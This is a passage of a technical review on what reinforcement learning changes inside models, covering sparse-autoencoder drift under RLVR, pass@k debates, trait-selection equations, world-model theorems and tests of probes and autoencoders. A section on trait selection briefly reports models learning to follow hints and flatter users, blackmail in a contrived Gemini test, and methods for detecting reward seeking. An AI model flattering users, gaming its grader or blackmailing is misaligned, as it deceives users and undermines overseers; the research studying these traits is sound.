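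For mathematics, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Many researchers use an algorithm called GRPO, a variant of PPO without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

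If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### One dictionary for the whole training run

Separately trained sparse autoencoders may not share features, so it is hard to follow a feature from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training one autoencoder on activations pooled from the base model and all its later checkpoints. They then froze the autoencoder, so each feature kept the same direction across checkpoints.

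Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers. They trained it on mathematics problems for 600 steps and compared 13 checkpoints. At layer 27, near the output, the autoencoder represented the model's 1,536 activations using 32 of 12,288 features at a time. They defined a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

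Only about ten features changed substantially, and they changed gradually. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The paper also lists drifts of up to 0.81 for single features, apparently on a different scale, so the trend across layers is more reliable than the sizes. The features that strengthened responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols that mark off formulas. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

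Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Every checkpoint received the same prompts, so the drift reflects a change in the network, not in the text it was processing. But the measure could miss changes that appear only in the middle of a calculation. The autoencoder also left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the measure would miss changes in that half too.

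### Right answers in the right format

An answer earned a reward of 1 only if the number was right and the model had put it inside a box or a pair of answer tags. In one example, the base model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left out the tags. After training, the model did essentially the same arithmetic and added them.

To separate these two things, the researchers counted strict accuracy, which requires a correct answer in the right format, and lenient accuracy, which ignores the format. They then steered the base model at layer 27 along the directions of the strengthened features, with different strengths α:

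| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base, steered with α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Base, steered with α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Base, steered with α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Random directions produced no such peak, which is good evidence that these features can cause the improvement. The scores are all consistent with a test of 120 problems. If that was the test size, the best steered model got only two more answers right than the trained one.

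According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but the paper doesn't show how this figure was calculated. By the table's figures, steering recovers (0.192 − 0.050) / (0.175 − 0.050), or about 114%, of the gain in strict accuracy. Neither percentage measures how much mathematical ability steering recovers, because most of the gain came from formatting.

Longer training had a larger effect. The scores had levelled off because the learning rate was shrinking, so Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model, a gain of 13 correct answers on 120 problems, and 98% of answers were in the right format. The size of the gain is uncertain because the base model's lenient score differed by three problems between this test and the steering test, but formatting can't account for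 the gain.

The researchers also found a set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than 0.01. Setting the arithmetic features to a high value in the base model recovered only 0.06 of the roughly 0.34 gain from training. These features stayed active while the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. Training seems to have changed how long the model keeps using features it already had, which holding them at a constant value can't reproduce.

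### Does training elicit abilities or create them?

Du and colleagues then tested whether the base model could already solve the problems that training seemed to teach it to solve. Using a separate model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they took 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token, and that it got right after training. When they sampled answers from the base model at random, a single sample was right 23.5% of the time, and 64 samples included a right answer for all 29 problems. Training had made successful solutions more frequent. But these problems were easy, so there was little room for training to produce solutions that the base model couldn't already find.

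Researchers call the chance of at least one right answer in k samples pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models on several mathematics benchmarks when given few attempts per problem, but the base models consistently caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. This can happen when training improves performance on some problems and worsens it on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) rises from 10% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from over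 99% to 50%. The benchmark results are the main behavioural evidence that reinforcement learning elicits abilities the model already has and somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve.

A right answer can also follow from wrong reasoning, and a lucky answer becomes more likely as the number of samples grows. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a version of pass@k that counts a sample only if its written reasoning is also correct, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They argue that RLVR promotes correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. The same objection applies to the result for the 29 problems, because it was based on counting right answers.

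Experiments that change what earns a reward give better evidence that training can create abilities. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), training a model on small sub-tasks it could already solve led it to construct long solutions absent from the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that, in a controlled sequence-writing task, sparse rewards kept a model within the limits of its starting point, while rewards that were dense and accurate enough taught it behaviour it had almost never produced.

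How often the model is rewarded explains much of this. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes all ten about once in ten billion attempts, so if it is rewarded only for finishing the task, it will almost never receive a reward. If each correct step is rewarded, the model receives a reward on a tenth of its attempts at the first step, and once it does that step reliably, it can practise the next. The two sides of the dispute have partly been studying different conditions, and the pass@k results don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

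A model may also gain an ability without gaining a feature, because it could combine old features into a solution it had never written before. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark, built with features known in advance, to test whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it. It is still unclear whether RLVR adds features to a language model or just changes when the model uses existing ones.

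### How far a small model's result reaches

Du and colleagues also studied models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The features that training strengthened most were again those for operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical notation. But removing features from the larger models gave inconclusive results, so the evidence that such features cause the improvement comes only from the 1.5-billion-weight models.

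Even on small models, how closely worked examples can match reinforcement learning depends on the task. In one comparison by the same researchers, the base model solved 39.6% of GSM8K problems, 74.8% when shown a few worked examples, and 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a harder set, the corresponding scores were 36.0%, 45.2% and 61.4%. The gain from worked examples was about 97% as large as the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K, but only about 36% as large on MATH-500.

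Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, tried to find which skills account for the gains from reinforcement learning in agents that search for information before answering. A trained agent and its untrained version split four jobs on each question: reasoning, deciding when to stop searching, writing search queries and extracting the final answer. Comparing all 16 ways of dividing the jobs showed how much each job contributed to the gain. Writing better queries never accounted for more than 15% of it. In larger models, and in those that already formatted their answers well, extracting the answer accounted for more of the gain and reasoning for less. Giving the answer properly therefore matters in models other than Du and colleagues', although this experiment only swapped which agent did each job and did not examine activations.

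Figures for the largest commercial models show that a 600-step run on a small model is a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning can achieve. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On a capability index that Anthropic uses, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Formatting is unlikely to account for differences like these, but the scores can't show whether the stronger models gained new features.

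### Why training makes some traits more common

Training predictably strengthened formatting, which was part of the reward. Training can also spread traits that aren't part of the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that researchers can test.

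Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked on the same problem and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be a trait's score in a given answer, T its average over all answers, and ω an answer's new probability divided by its old one. After one training step,

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if answers that show the trait become more likely. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers and two of them flatter the user. A training step changes the probabilities of the flattering answers to 0.35 and 0.25, and the probabilities of the other two to 0.25 and 0.15. The values of ω are then 1.4, 1, 1 and 0.6, the covariance is 0.1, and flattery rises from 50% to 60% of answers. The first answer may have become more likely only because its arithmetic was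 right.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right at least half of the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect. Following hints that are right half of the time earns only half of the possible reward, so the model had learned a proxy that earned less than doing the sums would have. The changes predicted by the equation were within 0.033 of the measured ones.

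The equation is true by definition, so that agreement shows only that researchers can estimate its terms well from samples. The equation accounts for the change in the model's probabilities using their values before and after a step, so it can't forecast the rest of a training run.

The second term, transmission, covers cases where the same answer gets a different score after training. This can happen if the trait is an internal feature and the network changes how it represents that feature. In the hint experiment the term is zero, because whether an answer follows the hint doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote it.

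In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 sparse autoencoder features from layer 12 of a model with 2 billion weights. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active over 20 steps of training, and those that correlated with failure became less active. The equation's estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.98. But they had frozen every layer up to the twelfth, so any given text produced the same activations there before and after training. The features' activity changed only because the model was writing different text. Du and colleagues instead took their measurements with the text fixed and the network free to change.

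Selection also depends on which patterns are available. In an earlier account, the behavioral selection model, Redwood Research combines a pattern's tendency to cause its own selection with a prior, which is how likely the pattern was to begin with. That account describes inputs and outputs and does not cover mechanisms inside the network.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that many safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini come from supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, rather than from reinforcement learning. Two of these, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the model that had written the examples, and filtering out bad examples often failed to remove them. Reinforcement learning also does not amplify the same traits in every model. Apollo Research and OpenAI had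 found a way to detect whether a model comes to care about pleasing its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied this method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect.

Freezing the early layers is often impractical in ordinary training, so anyone tracking a worrying trait inside a model has to account for the transmission term. The direction that represented the trait at the start may rotate, and activation along the original direction could then fall even though the trait is as common as before. Soubki and colleagues recommend rechecking the measure at later checkpoints and refitting it if necessary.

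## What competence forces an agent to represent

Networks can earn the same reward with different representations, as the DQN and PPO networks did in the maze. But any agent that does well on enough different tasks must have certain information about its environment, whatever its architecture and training. Researchers have been trying to prove versions of this since 1970, and how much they can prove depends mainly on which tasks the agent must do well on.

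### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made the best-known early attempt. A regulator responds to the state s of a system with an action r, and the two together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as uniform as possible, which they measure by entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule

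r = h(s)

To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall, the outcomes would be more uniform, so the regulator can't have been optimal. Therefore, all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them.

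Conant and Ashby call a regulator of this kind a model of the system, but the rule h can be trivial. Suppose a caretaker has to keep a storeroom equally dark in all weather. Leaving the shutters closed does this perfectly. Because "closed" is a fixed function of the weather, the caretaker counts as a model of the weather without observing it. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that such a permissive definition gives no evidence that agents need internal models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, also point out that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model.

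*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post by John Wentworth, proposes a repair. The regulator receives some data, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which of many games it has to play. Suppose any two different beliefs about the system require different play in at least one game. An optimal regulator then has to distinguish those beliefs in its summary. If it also stores as little as possible, its summary must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the data. The caretaker can forget the weather if the only job is to keep the room dark, but not if somebody may later ask whether to water the garden. The later theorems also rely on variety in the tasks or the environment.

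### Causal knowledge from changed environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that must keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They measure its performance by regret, δ, which they define as the best policy's expected utility minus the agent's.

They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables directly influence others, along with each variable's probabilities given its causes. A change is an intervention on this network, such as fixing a variable at a certain value.

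If the agent has zero regret after every such change and every random mixture of changes, then for almost all decision problems its choices determine the diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow roughly in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered diagram.

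The proof works by finding mixtures at which the best decision switches. Suppose pressing a button starts a fan with unknown probability p, and an agent must bet on whether the fan is running. The agent knows that the button will be pressed with probability q and that otherwise the fan will be held still. The fan then runs with probability qp, so a perfect agent starts betting on "running" when qp passes 0.5. If its bet switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. An agent can't bet correctly at every q without information equivalent to p.

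The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and these changes have to affect which decision is best. The agent's decision must not affect the utility by changing the environment, a condition that fits image classification but excludes mazes and most games. The agent may be told what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge.

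The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from training data. The same correlations can arise whether a label causes a feature or the feature causes the label. If nothing in the training data distinguishes these cases, no learning method can guarantee good decisions after interventions on the label or the feature. Similarly, an agent that has only seen the lamp and the maze's exit together has no evidence about what happens when somebody moves the lamp.

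### A model of what actions do

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their agent sees the full state and receives a goal made of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The environment has finitely many states, its rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent must satisfy

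chance of achieving the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

for every goal of up to n steps. Here δ is a relative form of regret, so δ = 0.1 means that the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy would.

The agent's choices then reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If P is the true probability of such a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

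√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit on the error is 0.07 for P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.05. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9) must contain fairly accurate information if it meets that standard on long enough goals. For this agent, the limit is 0.22 when n = 101 and 0.022 when n = 10,001. Rare transitions are an exception, because an error of 0.02 is large compared with a probability of 0.01.

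The result depends on goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be worked out from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step.

They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the agents did well on average, and as they learned to handle longer goals, the recovered model's average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

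An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach many goals than to cope with changes to its environment. Suppose a lamp and a door sensor always switch on together. An agent that knows how its actions affect the pair can plan any route without knowing whether the sensor switches on the lamp or the lamp triggers the sensor. It needs to know which one causes the other only if somebody unplugs one of them.

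### From regret to a wrong bet

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed this assumption but needed δ to be below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that knows nothing can choose between two opposite outcomes by flipping a coin. It then succeeds half the time, and since no policy can have a success probability above one, its relative regret is at most one half.

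Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random behaviour and requires only that regret is low on average. The argument starts with a bet between two opposite outcomes, one with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m. The number m is the margin. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its relative regret is

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

For example, suppose the outcomes have probabilities of 75% and 25%, so that m = 0.25. An agent that bets wrongly 30% of the time wins 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60% of its bets. The best policy wins 75%, so the regret is 1 − 0.60/0.75 = 0.2, which matches the formula. If the margin is at least γ, the chance of a wrong bet is therefore at most δ/c, where c = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

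Bets like this can measure a transition probability P. For each k from 0 to n, the agent bets on whether n attempts at an action will lead to a certain next state at most k times or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one side. If P is 0.7 and n is 10, a perfect agent bets on "more than k" for k = 0 to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 upwards. The estimate of P is the number of "more than k" bets minus a half, divided by n, which here is (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

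Low regret doesn't prevent mistakes when k is close to nP, because those bets are nearly coin flips and getting them wrong costs little. The share of such bets shrinks as n grows, and contributes at most t/√n to the error, where t = √((1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)). The remaining bets have a margin of at least γ, so the agent seldom gets them wrong. Averaged over all transitions,

average error ≤ t/√n + δ/c + O(1/n)

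where δ is now the average regret and O(1/n) is a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With γ = 0.25, c is 2/3 and t is about 1.73. For an average regret of 0.05, and leaving out the O(1/n) term, the bound is:

| Attempts, n | t/√n | δ/c | Bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.092 |

More attempts reduce only the first term. The bound holds for any γ between 0 and ½, so one can choose the γ that makes the bound smallest. But c is always below 1, so the second term stays above the average regret.

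Even an average error of 0.092 can be worse than guessing zero for every transition. The probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 20 states the average transition probability is 0.05, and so is the average error from guessing zero.

An agent can achieve low average regret without learning anything about what its actions do. Take a world with 20 states in which every action has one certain result. The agent always bets on "at most k" and then wanders at random until it has made its attempts, which it eventually will because the goals have no deadline. The bet is right for the 19 next states that an action never leads to and nearly always wrong for the one it does lead to. The agent's average regret is therefore just under 0.05, the figure used in the table. The stricter condition in Richens and colleagues' theorem excludes this agent, which fails completely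 on some goals. An average guarantee is informative only when the regret is much smaller than one divided by the number of states.

### What an agent has to remember

When an agent sees only part of the state, low regret no longer determines the transition probabilities, because one observation may match several states. Cifuentes' theorem covers such environments, but Nayebi notes that its goals still refer to the full state. Nayebi instead uses bets about future observations to determine which histories the agent's memory must distinguish.

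Suppose two corridors end in identical doors. One door leads to the exit 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. If the agent's memory is the same in both corridors, it must bet the same way in both, so its chances of a wrong bet at the two doors add up to 1. Its average chance of a wrong bet is one half, and its average regret on this pair is c/2, or a third. In general,

average regret ≥ q · c/2

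where q is how often the evaluation presents a pair of pasts that the agent's memory merges although they call for opposite bets with a margin of at least γ. With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05, q can be at most 0.15.

Such bets reveal only which outcome the agent treats as more likely. Events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on an event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

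*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work out from its own experience which of several environments it is in. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same place, and any good policy has to pass through that place. The paper proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with a different memory in each. If the environments differ but the same actions are good in both, this theorem doesn't require the agent to tell them apart.

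A further theorem covers memory that contains enough information to predict the values of a set of probe goals, each of which tests what one action will do next. From such memory, a decoder can recover approximately what actions do from the current state, but only in as much detail as the goals test.

Yamin and colleagues tested both ideas in ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent must take the upper or lower arm. In some attempts the up and down controls are swapped, and nothing the agent sees in the corridor shows this. Guessing at the fork would succeed half the time. A DQN agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, often hesitating at the fork until time ran out. The theorem explains why it couldn't do well, but not why it did worse than guessing. The researchers attribute that to contradictory training signals. An agent that saw its last three steps succeeded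 88% of the time, and two recurrent agents succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. A recurrent agent that was told about the controls also reached only 78%, so the recurrent agents' failures may be due more to training than to missing information.

When the agents first reached the fork, linear probes could not detect from any agent's activations whether the controls were swapped. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, the probes were right 97% to 100% of the time, but their accuracy stayed at 50% for the agent without memory. A decoder that predicted the next position at the fork from one recurrent agent's memory was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result.

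### The same information in another form

These theorems establish what information an agent must have, but not where or in what form its network stores that information. Richens and colleagues recover a model of the environment by giving the agent many goals and recording its choices, without looking at its activations. They point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that plans badly may also have information that its choices don't reveal, and a probe of its activations might find it.

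Nayebi proves that two agents' memories can be made to match only up to a recoding, a reversible translation of one memory into the other. Even this requires both agents to have vanishing regret on the same bets and to store no more than those bets require, though trained networks often have room to store more.

A pair of coordinates shows what recoding allows. Suppose one agent stores its position as x = 3 and y = 1. Another stores

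u = (x + y)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and v = (x − y)/√2 ≈ 1.41

These are the same coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation loses no information, since x = (u + v)/√2, so both agents can act equally well. But the second agent has no single unit for x. If a researcher raises u by 1, both x and y go up by 0.71. A linear probe would find x in either network, but the theorems also allow far more complicated recodings that a linear probe can't read.

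Extra assumptions make it possible to undo a rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn by predicting their own representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. Earlier work showed that such a network can recover the hidden variables of a simple world up to a rotation. In that world, the variables are independent, each follows a standard Gaussian (bell curve) distribution, and all drift at the same rate. Their joint distribution is perfectly round, so it looks the same after any rotation, and no statistic of the representation can reveal whether the variables are mixed.

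Zheng and colleagues therefore look at how the observations depend on the variables. If x affects sensors 1 and 2, and y affects sensors 2 and 3, there are four dependencies. After the rotation, u and v each affect all three sensors, so there are six. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers x and y, except for their order and signs. The proof requires that every variable affect a different set of sensors, though the sets may overlap, and that the effects of different variables on a sensor not cancel in any fixed mixture. If x and y affected the same sensors, the rotation would not change the count.

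This condition can fail in ordinary cases. Over a whole game of Pong, the ball's horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel the ball can reach, so raw pixels can't separate them in this way. Summing the brightness of each row and column first would separate them, but then an engineer would have supplied the coordinates.

In tests on simulated data and rendered images, the method did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true values. Zheng and colleagues have not tried it on a physical robot. The method needs a network that has kept the whole state, and an agent trained only on reward may not keep it all. For example, MuZero's predicted states in Chaser had lost the character's precise position.

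### Which agents meet the conditions

The game-playing agents in the earlier cases don't meet the conditions of the theorems about goals, because each pursues one objective and can't be given another. Some of their environments also break the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. For example, a Sokoban box pushed into a corner stays there for the rest of the level. Richens and Everitt's theorem about changed environments doesn't apply either, because these agents' actions affect what happens next. Yamin and colleagues cite an extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) that covers such tasks, but it still requires the agent to cope with a wide range of changes. The CoinRun agents failed after a single change, running past the coin when it was moved.

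A narrow agent needs to represent much less to perform well. KataGo could win ordinary games of Go without judging rings of stones correctly. But a narrow agent can still learn more than its task requires. The Sokoban network's weights encode that pushing a box moves it one square, although no theorem guaranteed that they would.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent misses the required standard by a clear margin on every goal in some set, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same agent meets the standard on all of them. For example, suppose the standard allows a 5% failure rate, and the agent succeeds less than half the time on ten-step goals that the best policy always achieves. The false model then has at least one transition probability that is wrong by more than 0.023. A researcher who assumes that such an agent is competent could therefore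 infer the wrong model.

Language-model agents come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, because people can give them a huge variety of goals in words. But their environments change, are only partly visible to them, and allow some actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. For most of their tasks, nobody knows the best possible success rate, so nobody can calculate their regret. The theorems make it plausible that broadly competent agents have predictive information about their environments, but don't yet provide error bounds for any particular language-model agent.

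If engineers want an agent to distinguish two situations, they can train it on tasks that it can't do well without telling them apart, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in some training levels. These tasks have to be common enough, because ignoring a distinction that rarely matters barely affects the agent's average performance, as with the cheese that rarely moved.

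## How to check whether a representation captures what matters

The theorems do not determine which information a network uses, so engineers have to examine the trained network. In the seven cases, researchers looked for different things and used different tests. Chess and Go have separate rows here because their tests had little in common.

| Case | What researchers looked for | Main tests | Present? | Used? | Reliable when correlations break? |
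|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Symmetric positions; positions with the same best move | Similarity of activations | Yes, but DQN and PPO differed | Untested | Untested |
| Atari (Pong) | The ball and the opponent's paddle | Saliency maps; hiding or stopping the opponent | Inferred from behaviour | Yes, the opponent's paddle | No |
| CoinRun | Coins, buzzsaws and enemies | Attribution; edits to weights; moving the coin | Yes | Yes, for obstacles | No, for the coin |
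| Chess | Human concepts; future moves | Probes; patching | Yes | Yes, for future moves | Untested |
| Go | Whether a ring of stones is safe | A trained attacker; comparing activations | In part | Untested | No |
| Sokoban | Planned routes | Probes; steering; edits to channels | Yes | Yes | In part |
| MuZero | Positions and rewards in predicted states | Decoders; changing a reward | In part | Untested | Slow to adapt |
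| Language models | Features that training strengthens | A shared sparse autoencoder; steering; removal | Yes | Yes, in the smallest model | Untested |

Few rows have an answer in all of the last three columns, and the answers in a row often concern different features. In the CoinRun row, the evidence of use is about buzzsaws and enemies, while the evidence of failure is about the coin.

### When a probe does the work itself

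A probe may score well because it has learned the concept from its training labels, even if the network never computed that concept. Researchers can check for this with a control task, which trains the probe on meaningless labels. In a 5 × 5 maze whose goal never moves, for example, researchers could flip a coin for each of the 25 squares and label every picture with the result for the square where the agent stands. If a probe scores 95% on "the goal is to the left" and 90% on the coin flips, it can evidently learn almost any rule about squares, so the 95% is weak evidence that the network computed the goal's direction. If it scored 55% on the coin flips, the 95% would be much stronger evidence. Keeping the probe small also helps, as in the Sokoban study.

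Another control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which still passes on much of its input. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, did this with π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random frame where the concept is true higher than one where it is false. Guessing gives 0.5. In the part of the network that processes images and text, probes reached a median of 0.998, but they reached 0.87 in an untrained copy. About three quarters of the improvement over guessing therefore required no training of the network. In the part that computes actions, probes reached at least 0.997 in the trained network and 0.51 in the untrained one, which is much better evidence of learning.

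A low score is also hard to interpret, because the probe may be unable to read information that is there.

### What interventions and changed environments can miss

An intervention can push activations outside their normal range. If a feature varies between 0 and 4 in ordinary play and a researcher sets it to 6, the later layers receive an input they have never processed before. Behaviour may then change only because the network is disrupted, which is why the comparison with random changes matters. Patching in activations from a real input keeps each value realistic, but the combination of values may still never occur in ordinary play.

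Removing a feature can have little effect if the network can detect the same thing in other ways, as with the buzzsaws in CoinRun. Larger networks may have much more of this duplication. In π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues used 4,425 named features that covered 31 concepts, or about 143 per concept. If removing one of these features changed nothing, the network might still use the concept.

Changing the environment avoids both problems because the network runs unaltered. But the test covers only the correlations that someone thought to break. For example, KataGo's developers trained it against attacks that used rings of stones, and a new attacker then beat it without a ring.

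### Sparse autoencoders and known features

The central difficulty in checking a learned representation is that probes need a list of concepts to look for, but no one specified the network's features in advance. The Sokoban researchers, for example, had to guess that the network stored its plan as a map.

Sparse autoencoders need no such list, but it is hard to tell whether one has found a real network's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 feature directions from a set of 3,200. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

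When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them learned directions close to only 3 of the 3,200 features (cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of directions active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

The researchers then made some features active about once in 16 inputs and others about once in 300,000, since real features also vary widely in frequency. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. A rare feature barely affects the average reconstruction error, so an autoencoder may miss the features that matter in the unusual situations where an agent fails.

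Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder random. These part-random versions did nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Part-random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a feature is active from its label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
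| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came from a version whose directions were only partly random, since each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of a learned one, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. Versions with completely fixed random parts explained only about 60% of the variance and scored around 0.6 on changing facts. Training the directions helps, but a convincing label is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a feature the network uses.

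A harder labelling test separates trained features from random ones more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored each feature on passages written to match a different feature's name. A feature active on almost any text would wrongly pass this test, so lower scores are better. Sparse autoencoder features scored 2–4%, while individual neurons and random directions scored 36–66%. This is consistent with the earlier result, because these random directions had no trained encoder to make them selective.

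The benchmarks that researchers use to compare autoencoders have problems. Two of them measure whether removing selected features affects one concept and spares others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), scores on both fell as autoencoders trained for longer, when researchers removed 500 features at a time. The most reliable benchmark, which used probes on 113 datasets, varied by only about 0.2% between repeats but still did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

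Rescaling the activations can also change which features an autoencoder finds. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied activations scaled by a network's output layer. If the layer multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error in the second. Undoing the scaling loses no information, but it changed how well the autoencoder recovered the features. The recovery score rose from 0.506 to 0.913 on one kind of synthetic data and fell from 0.836 to 0.482 on another. The best scale depends on how the features were generated, which nobody knows for a real network.

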